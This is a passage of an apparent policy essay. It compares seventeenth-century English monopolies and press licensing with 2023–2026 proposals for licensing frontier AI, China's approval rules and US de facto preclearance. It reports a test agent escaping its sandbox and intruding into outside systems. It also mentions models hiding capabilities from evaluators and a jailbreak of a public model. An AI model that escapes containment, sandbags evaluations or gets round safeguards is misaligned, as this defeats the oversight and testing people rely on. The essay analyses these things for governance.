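Soap is the fullest example of what the exemption allowed. In 1623, the year before the Statute, two inventors named Jones and Palmer received a patent for a hard soap. When London's aldermen had it tested, their committee found that it washed coarse linen as well as ordinary soap, but only with much effort, and that it destroyed fine linen. Little more happened until January 1632, when Charles incorporated a group of investors as the Company of Soapmakers of Westminster to buy the patent and use it.

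The company agreed to make 5,000 tons a year and pay the king £4 per ton, or £20,000 a year. Yamamoto (2025), in *Washerwomen, Invisible Agency and the Making of a Constitutional Crisis*, calculates that this was more than 3 percent of the crown's yearly revenue. The company planned to reduce imports by using only English oil and English potash, an alkali made from wood ash.

The public reasons for the company were respectable. In *A Proclamation concerning the wellmaking of soap*, issued in June 1632, Charles said he wanted to promote native goods and prevent fraud. He also accused London's independent soap boilers of charging too much for bad soap, because they were not governed "by any good Orders".

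The company gained a monopoly by controlling a quality test that its competitors were bound to fail. Its charter allowed its searchers to test everyone else's soap and seize any sold without approval, though it did not give the company the sole right to make soap. The proclamation then prohibited imported soap and potash, and required makers to use vegetable oil. Independent boilers used whale or fish oil, so their soap could not pass. The company later received permission to use fish oil itself when supplying dyers and other customers who objected to the new soap.

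In November 1632 Thomas Overman and fifteen other independent soap boilers were accused in the Star Chamber of making forbidden soap, refusing inspection and conspiring to raise prices. The court fined them between £500 and £1,500 each, sent them to prison and barred them from the trade. Two died in custody. The court also ruled that nobody could start a new soap business without its consent, and confined soap making to within a mile of London, Westminster or Bristol.

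The company refused applications from soap makers who had completed the usual seven-year apprenticeship. Later orders forbade people to make soap at home, even for their own use, and barred shopkeepers from selling any soap but the company's. According to figures Price takes from a pamphlet of 1641, soft soap cost 50 to 54 shillings a barrel before the monopoly and rose to almost 75. The pamphlet appeared while Parliament was attacking monopolists, so its author may have chosen the worst prices. But the increase of 40 to 50 percent is close to the price increase under the salt monopoly in the same decade.

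London's washerwomen also resisted. Yamamoto estimates that 9,000 to 30,000 women in the city did laundry, and explains that the more alkaline English potash in the soap hurt their hands. Elizabeth Tucker, who lived in one of the poorest parishes, petitioned against the soap, and a group of women confronted the lord mayor, who had certified it as "good, sweet, and serviceable" after a public test. The women knew from daily work that it was not. Yamamoto argues that their refusal to use it helped bring the company down.

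The company lost its charter in a struggle at court. The lord treasurer, the Earl of Portland, had protected it, and Price reports that it paid him a few thousand pounds in bribes. Archbishop William Laud supported the independent boilers, who kept offering the king more. After Portland's death, the company raised its promised payment from £4 to £6 a ton to keep the privilege. In 1637 the boilers won the privilege by offering £8.

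The soap boilers also had to pay the Westminster company £43,000 to give up its rights, besides buying its works and materials. Price estimates the company's profit at close to £30,000 after lawsuits and a payment to the king, though he is not certain that the boilers paid the full £43,000. Until then, the king had received little or nothing from the company. By about 1640, soap brought him £30,825 a year, more than any other monopoly. Charles had learned to charge for each unit sold, which made the soap monopoly a fairly effective tax that Parliament had never approved.

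The new company was no gentler than the old one. In *A Proclamation touching the Corporation of Sope-makers of London*, Charles again spoke of preventing "falsities and deceits", and the company's members were soon searching for illegal producers, as they had once been searched. They had bought their way back into their own trade and had a large debt to recover.

### What the Long Parliament changed

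Charles revoked a long list of patents in 1639, shortly before he had to call a Parliament, but left out several of the most profitable. In the debates that followed, John Pym told the Commons that the king received only £30,000 of the £230,000 that the wine patent brought in. Sir John Colepepper described the legal trick behind the new monopolies, saying that their holders "shelter themselves under the name of a Corporation".

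The Long Parliament, which opened in November 1640, expelled monopolists from the House of Commons and canceled many of the grants. An act listed in British History Online's *Statutes of the Realm* freed the gunpowder trade, which the Statute of 1624 had left to the crown. In the summer of 1641, Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. *This Court Doth Keep All England in Quiet* (Earle, 2018) connects the abolition with the perceived abuses of Charles's rule. Abolishing the court probably did more than the Statute to stop the old methods of enforcement, because the crown had relied on it to punish people whom ordinary judges might have freed.

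Yet Parliament left the London soap company alone, though it had condemned the Westminster company that preceded it. From 1643 Parliament itself taxed soap, and Price suggests that the tax was easier to collect from one organized body of producers. Independent boilers sued the London company under the Statute of Monopolies, complaining that it broke into their houses, seized their equipment and imprisoned them. The company fought the case for fifteen years.

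In 1656 the Court of Exchequer decided for the company. The judge said that the law had always allowed patents for the good ordering of a trade, even if they hurt some individuals, but not patents that put a trade "into one or a few hands only". This distinction might have counted against the Westminster investors, who were outsiders to the business. The London company included most of the city's established soap makers, so it counted as regulation. Parliament had passed a law against monopolies, but it found this one useful and stopped the company's opponents when they tried to appeal.

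### Trading companies

The exemption for companies of merchants protected an even larger set of privileges. The Merchant Adventurers controlled much of the cloth trade with northern Europe, and the East India Company had held the sole right to English trade with Asia since 1600. Merchants in ports such as Bristol disliked London's companies, and members of Parliament for those ports had attacked the companies since at least the 1570s. But the companies had supporters in the Commons too, and Dent thinks the exemption resulted from bargaining between the two sides.

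Thomas Sandys, a merchant outside the East India Company, challenged its monopoly in the 1680s by preparing a ship to trade in Asia. In *East India Company v Sandys*, the King's Bench under Chief Justice George Jeffreys ruled for the company. The judges held that the king had a power over trade with foreign countries, especially non-Christian ones, that he did not have over trade at home. Sandys could not rely on the Statute, because it expressly exempted merchant companies. He also could not easily use *Darcy*, because the company had not taken an existing English trade from anyone.

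Parliament changed the rule after the revolution of 1688, in which it replaced James II with William and Mary and gained lasting control over the crown. In 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an act of Parliament prohibited it. Four years later Parliament passed such an act, giving the privilege to a group that offered to lend the government £2 million at 8 percent. The old company had offered £700,000 at 4 percent. The two companies later merged, leaving the trade as exclusive as before.

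In this sale, unlike a Tudor grant, competing bidders made their case openly and the money went to the state. But a merchant with no share in either company was still shut out, and he could no longer object that only Parliament had the power to exclude him.

### Licensing the press

Printing was the one trade in which the crown feared the product more than it wanted the income. A press could spread heretical or rebellious texts faster than officials could collect them. In 1557 Queen Mary and her husband Philip chartered the Stationers' Company, a body of London printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search for illegal presses and destroy what they found.

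The arrangement gave the government inspectors who knew the business and worked without a salary, and it gave the stationers a means of suppressing competitors. A member who entered a book in the company's register also gained the sole right to print it. *Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025) describes the arrangement as an alliance between the state and an interest group, and argues that such alliances are hard to correct from inside and tend to last until an outside event disrupts them.

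The end of the Star Chamber was one such event, since its decrees had supported the system. Printing expanded rapidly, and in 1643 Parliament restored licensing under its own authority. John Milton attacked that decision the next year in *Areopagitica*, without much immediate effect. The Licensing Act of 1662 put the system into a statute. Each book needed a license before printing, granted at an official censor's discretion. The act also aimed to reduce the number of master printers in London to twenty by leaving vacancies unfilled. This limit made the censors' work easier and each remaining printer's place more valuable.

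The act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, was revived in 1685, and expired for good in 1695, when the Commons refused another renewal. The House gave mostly practical reasons, citing the stationers' monopoly of classical texts, the fees and delays, the searches of private houses, and the vagueness of a ban on "offensive" books. Because the act would expire on its own, members could end it without agreeing on a principle of free speech or passing a repeal.

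New London newspapers appeared within weeks, and printers set up in towns that the act had closed to them. The government still prosecuted authors and printers for seditious libel, after publication and before a jury, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. The stationers repeatedly asked for a new licensing law, and when that failed they asked for protection of authors' and publishers' property. In 1710 Parliament gave authors of new books the exclusive right to print them for fourteen years, renewable once, which they could sell to a publisher. This was the beginning of modern copyright, and Parliament took the fourteen-year term from the Statute of Monopolies, which had set it for inventions.

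Cinar sees parallels with AI, another technology that both governments and large firms want to control, and advises including a wide range of interests in its regulation. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025) quotes Cinar comparing the influence of today's technology giants with that of the powerful groups that shaped press regulation. Cinar also recognizes that the two settings are very different. Seventeenth-century officials were trying to suppress opinions, and a regulator trying to prevent a physical disaster has a better case for checking in advance. But if an industry's leading firms provide the experts who judge everyone else, the worry about the inspectors' incentives applies in both cases.

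### A charter of economic freedom, or a transfer of power?

American judges and legal scholars have often treated *Darcy* and the Statute as a kind of economic constitution, by which England rejected state monopolies in principle and made a narrow exception for inventors. Price holds a moderate version of this view. He thinks the common law was already against such monopolies and that Parliament had to restate it because the crown kept evading it. He also thinks the long struggle ended in a victory for freedom.

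Dent sees the statute as the result of three compromises rather than a principled victory: the crown gave up some powers for war money, the Commons accepted the exemptions the Lords wanted, and members who spoke for London's companies bargained with those who spoke for other ports. He also sees little evidence that abuses were worse in 1624 than earlier in James's reign, which suggests that the timing depended on politics.

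Nachbar argues that the statute's main result was to reassert Parliament's control of the economy. Most politicians of the period believed that the state should manage trade for the nation's benefit, and they distrusted open competition because it might drive prices too low for craftsmen to live on. They objected to the king making these decisions without them. The statute's exemption for acts of Parliament, the soap case of 1656 and the sale of the East India trade in 1698 all fit this account well.

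Even if members of Parliament passed the Statute for selfish reasons, it also gave people outside their circle the right to sue for treble damages. That right was hard to use in the 1630s, because the king had no Parliament to answer to and could punish opponents in a court of his own. A trader had a much better chance of relying on the Statute in 1695 than in 1635, although its wording had not changed.

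The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast put the turning point later. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), they argue that the Stuart kings' need for money made all property insecure. A king could sell a monopoly over someone's existing trade, then revoke it after the buyer had invested. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to raise money or change the rules, so lenders and investors could trust the government's promises. As evidence, they cite the growth of government borrowing from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the later fall in interest rates.

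Critics have questioned both the date and the size of the effect. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no clear change around 1688 in returns on land and other private investments. If property had become much safer, investors should have accepted lower returns. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that the interest the government paid stayed high and unstable for decades afterward, and moved more with wars than with constitutional reforms.

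These findings weaken the claim that 1688 quickly made England richer, but they are less informative about monopolies, because a soap boiler's risk of losing his trade to a courtier would hardly affect the average return on farmland. The record is fairly clear that after 1688 the crown could no longer take a trade from the people in it and give it to a favorite on its own authority. Parliament still could, and the East India bidders found that it was willing to do so for money.

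## What would AI licensing proposals require, and why license at all?

Like many petitions to James I, the best-known early request for AI licensing came from someone whose business would need the license. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could take the license away from a company that broke its safety standards. Unlike a patentee, Altman did not ask for a right that his rivals would lack, and he said the rules should not burden smaller companies working below the threshold. But OpenAI had released the strongest model then available two months earlier, so it could expect to pass tests that others might fail.

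That July, Anderljung and colleagues argued at greater length for regulating frontier models, with licenses only for the riskiest activities. In September, two members of the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short outline for a law. Under their outline, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as face recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The outline gave no numerical threshold.

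Support for the idea then faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift from licensing toward a lighter requirement that developers write and publish their own safety plans. Altman changed his position too, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory government test before release, but developers could go ahead after a deadline and officials could not block the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as the testing agency had the staff to keep up.

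Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require even less. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop. A leading company first made licensing famous, but by 2026 two of the three strongest developers were asking Congress for something weaker.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress moved the other way after a series of accidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. None of their bills had become law by early December.

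| Proposal | What would need permission | Who would decide | Who is covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release, which is unlawful unless the developer takes part in government testing | Department of Energy | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Introduced September 2025; sponsors sought a vote a year later |
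| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing in advance; officials could suspend training, internal use or release in an emergency | Department of Commerce | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No general approval, but officials could block a dangerous model | New regulator in Commerce, using private auditors | Advanced models | Representative Lori Trahan's version; her Republican partner had not joined it |
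| MONITOR Act | Release | New regulator in Commerce, using private auditors | Advanced models | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release, after government tests | Department of Commerce | Frontier models | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No permission available, because the ban is permanent | New Cabinet-level department | Superintelligent systems | Introduced September 23, 2026 |

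Only the MONITOR Act plainly proposes a license. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes close to licensing. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The practical difference from MONITOR matters when officials are slow. They can stop a release by doing nothing if their approval is required, but if they must object to stop it, they have to make a decision and take responsibility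 for it.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three December texts, partly because it could also limit how fast a company's models improve. They criticize its timing. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other duties would begin after 18 months, which is several generations of frontier models.

Hawley and Blumenthal's second proposal is more cautious than their 2023 outline. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed for its tests, which could include the code, the training data and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anyone who broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated could lawfully release a model that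 the department had just described as dangerous. It also doesn't say how much cooperation is enough, so officials could hold up a release by asking for more material.

The two senators seem to have meant the program partly as research. The department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, which could include licenses. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

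The July version of the FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors instead of the developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce to inspect them. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. An auditor who found the danger imminent would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend work on the model. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and violating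 an order could cost $10 million a day.

Trahan's revision would add an evaluation system and a power to block dangerous models, but it would still lack binding federal safety standards. It also dropped the July version's override of state laws.

Under the July text, a developer's duties depend partly on its size. A developer enters the second tier only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A start-up with no sales would therefore stay in the lowest tier even after spending $3 billion. It would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety plan or an annual audit. This lightens the burden on newcomers, but it leaves a gap, because a company without customers can still build a dangerous model.

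The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could lower them to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department of Energy could propose any new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

The stage at which the rule applies may matter more than the wording of the test. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes an accident that no license for release could have prevented. OpenAI was evaluating an agent that ran on two of its models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. The agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the evaluation.

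Even SAFE's tests before internal use might not have prevented this accident, since it happened during a test. To prevent it, a regulator would need rules on how companies contain models they are still building, which comes closer to a license to train. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would cover a developer once it started a large enough training run, but it would forbid only release.

Other proposals mix these elements. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up testing before deployment. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial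 Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Because the ban would apply to everyone, nobody could lobby for a license to build superintelligence. This avoids the problem of favored license holders, but it also gives up whatever good such systems might do.

Politics was the main obstacle to all these bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act before the November elections and that President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors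 would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

### China's approval system

China has required approval for public AI services since August 15, 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. The government calls the procedure a filing, but a company has to pass a review before it can launch. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examines the application, then sends it to the national office. The rules apply to services that are open to the public in China and able to influence opinion. They do not cover research or a company's internal use, so a developer may train any model without this approval.

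A technical standard of February 2024 specifies the tests applicants must run. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking the model's answers. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a model that refuses everything cannot pass. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with political content and including discrimination and violations of privacy.

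The regulator had approved 117 services by March 2024, 302 by the end of that year and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that build an application on an approved model can use a simpler local registration, and they had registered 105 applications this way by the end of 2024.

These numbers are good evidence that compulsory approval need not leave a market with a handful of sellers. Young companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax won approval alongside giants such as Baidu. But the regulator's lists omit the services it refused and the companies that never applied. The approved companies also don't have to compete with American chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are absent from the Chinese market. And an American license for catastrophic risk would require finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which costs much more than checking a chatbot's answers to a few thousand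 questions. We can learn little from China's numbers about how many newcomers could afford that.

### Why ask for permission first?

Most laws against dangerous conduct apply after the fact. A company that sells a harmful product pays damages or a fine, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two of his four considerations favor regulation, because a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does and may escape a lawsuit. The other two usually favor liability, because companies tend to know more about their own risks than officials do and courts need to act only when something has gone wrong.

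Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and $1 billion of extra safety work would remove the danger. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the work is worth doing. But a developer with $10 billion in assets cannot pay more than that, even if it loses every lawsuit. Its expected bill is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it saves money by skipping the work. A company with $1 trillion in assets would expect to pay the full $5 billion and would do the work without any regulator.

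Liability does less to restrain companies that have less to lose, so this part of the argument for licensing is strongest for start-ups, which are also the companies a costly license is most likely to shut out. Compulsory insurance might provide some of the missing restraint without a license, but only if insurers would cover such enormous losses.

A separate reason to check models before release is that some harm can't be undone. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor the government can get the copies back. Stolen weights can't be recovered either, though a license to release would not prevent theft. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that developers struggle to stop misuse after a model is in wide use. When England let press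 licensing lapse in 1695, it could still prosecute authors after publication. Punishment is a poorer substitute for licensing when the thing published can help strangers cause a disaster for years afterward.

On knowledge, Shavell's reasoning suggests leaving the decision to whoever understands the risk best, which in AI is usually the developer. But a developer also has reasons to keep bad news private. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. An approval system can change this by withholding approval until the applicant produces the evidence. The developer's better knowledge is therefore a reason for officials not to design its safety measures, but it is no reason to excuse the developer from showing its results.

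All of this assumes that the tests work. If the test in the example above catches a dangerous model half the time, it prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, which would justify a test and a delay that together cost $1 billion. If it catches one only a tenth of the time, it prevents $500 million, which is less than the cost. A test might fail because a model hides its true capabilities. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists this among the dangers to look for and calls for blind evaluations where feasible. If officials can't measure the danger, a license would still impose its costs and might also give the public a false sense of safety.

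### What lighter rules could and could not prevent

By the time the December bills appeared, California, New York and Illinois had already enacted laws built around safety plans and incident reports. None of these laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. Under California's, the largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours.

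These laws can expose a company that quietly drops a safety measure it had promised, and a prompt report of a near miss can help other developers avoid the same mistake. But the company largely writes its own promises, so it can obey the law by publishing a weak plan and following it. Reports also come after the event, sometimes too late to help victims limit the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, well within a 15-day limit.

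Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies its law to affect regulation in other states and abroad. Congress has already been influenced. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, closely follows the three state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act took the opposite view, and Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

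An audit gives outsiders a reason to believe a company's reports. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act uses two kinds of audit. For large developers, an auditor checks whether the company has followed its own plan. For the very largest, a licensed organization also judges whether the plan is good enough. The first kind could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but it would pass one that never promised any tests. The second could also find that the company's promises were inadequate. Neither auditor could stop a release without help from the government.

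The July bill's emergency orders would provide that help without making every developer ask for permission. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, an order might prevent most of the damage a license would, provided officials learned of the danger in time. It would come too late if the developer had already released the weights. An order also requires someone to notice a problem and prove it, whereas a license requires the developer to make its case first.

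Liability requires even less of officials. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and the Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Either rule would give a rich company a reason to look for dangers no regulator had thought of, and a newcomer could enter the market without waiting for approval. Liability can also compensate victims, which a license alone does not. It works badly when many models could have contributed to an attack and nobody can show which one did, or when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

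Some reformers would trade part of that liability for private supervision. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government license private bodies to set and enforce safety standards. Joining one would be voluntary, but developers that joined and met its standards would get a safe harbor, meaning legal protection from certain lawsuits over harm that users do with their models. The government could revoke the license of a body that supervised its members carelessly. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

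A private body could revise its standards faster than a legislature, and a developer unhappy with one body could move to another. Because the bodies would depend on developers for fees, they may compete by being lenient. The safe harbor would then remove the lawsuits that had kept developers careful, and a reckless company could decline to join. OpenAI's own June proposal ruled out any blanket safe harbor for severe harm, though the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it stated this as a single principle and left lawmakers to turn it into a usable standard. Newcomers could legally sell a model without a certificate, but the certificate would become a license in practice if insurers and large customers refused to deal with any developer that lacked one.

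## Does the present American practice resemble royal grants?

Since June 2026, American officials have in effect decided when companies may release the strongest AI models, although no statute requires companies to ask them. The MONITOR Act would write this de facto licensing into law. The practice grew out of worries about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which is useful both for repairing computer systems and for breaking into them.

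Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developers and officials would choose together. Trump had rejected a draft with a 90-day review because he feared it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

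Under section 3(c), this plan authorized no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But section 5 preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take two models off the market.

### Eighteen days in June

The department's letter reached Anthropic on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

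The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen it used to find a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The warning apparently came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also develops its own models. According to ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to someone in the administration the day before the letter arrived.

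On June 26 the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

The government treated OpenAI differently. OpenAI had planned to open its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI said it did not want such government control over access to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026), but called cooperation the best way to reach a wider release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

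No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government use export controls to shut down a competitor's models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls those controls an implicit threat against every later frontier model. Dean Ball, who had proposed private governance of AI the year before, reached a similar conclusion from the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for approval.

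### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the end of July and told only some companies what it contained. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Several officials take part in each review, and no single office is responsible for it. Developers with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out.

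Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 4 to ask what standards it was using and under what legal authority. One of them, Adam Schiff, introduced the MONITOR Act four months later. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, quotes the letter at length. The senators accepted that the government might have been responding to real dangers, but warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models.

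On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Writing for the plaintiff, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the White House and its agencies now control which AI models reach the market and who may use them. The government replied on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, mainly citing national security and commercial confidentiality.

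The White House's list of the records it withheld includes a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The earliest message is from June 25, so officials were approving named customers five weeks before they had finished the rules. The government pointed to only one document on the framework's legal authority, a May draft of the executive order.

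A Semafor columnist offers a milder explanation for the secrecy: the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide. The framework's length and missing definitions make this plausible. But it would not reassure a developer waiting for approval, because officials without a method have to rely on their own judgment. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two articles represent one critic's view.

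In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, a supposedly independent division, were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). If that office can influence the test results, it can influence releases without formally refusing one.

The administration has also sought promises about companies' internal safety work. On September 29 Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord, and in early December they agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no date by which to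 finish their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. On paper this is much weaker than a license, although the executive order was also voluntary on paper.

### Can an answer from a chatbot be an export?

The Commerce Department based its June letter on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately inform a company that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security notes that the department has used such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But a chip physically leaves the country, whereas Fable's foreign users only sent questions to computers that Anthropic controlled.

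The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with the department's position. One regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national and identified no military-intelligence use. Export rules also contain an exception for widely distributed software, which Anthropic might have been able to use.

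The largest problem concerns foreigners inside the United States. Giving a foreign national controlled technology on American soil can legally count as exporting it, but only if the giver "releases" the technology. A person who uses Fable sees its answers but never the model's weights or code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

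The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the legal backing for the letter is "novel and uncertain".

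In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the controls. The department withdrew them a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

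Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. Under the voluntary framework, however, a company that agrees to a request has received no order to challenge. As long as developers would rather cooperate than sue, courts will therefore do little to limit de facto licensing, despite its weak legal basis.

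### Was the intervention justified?

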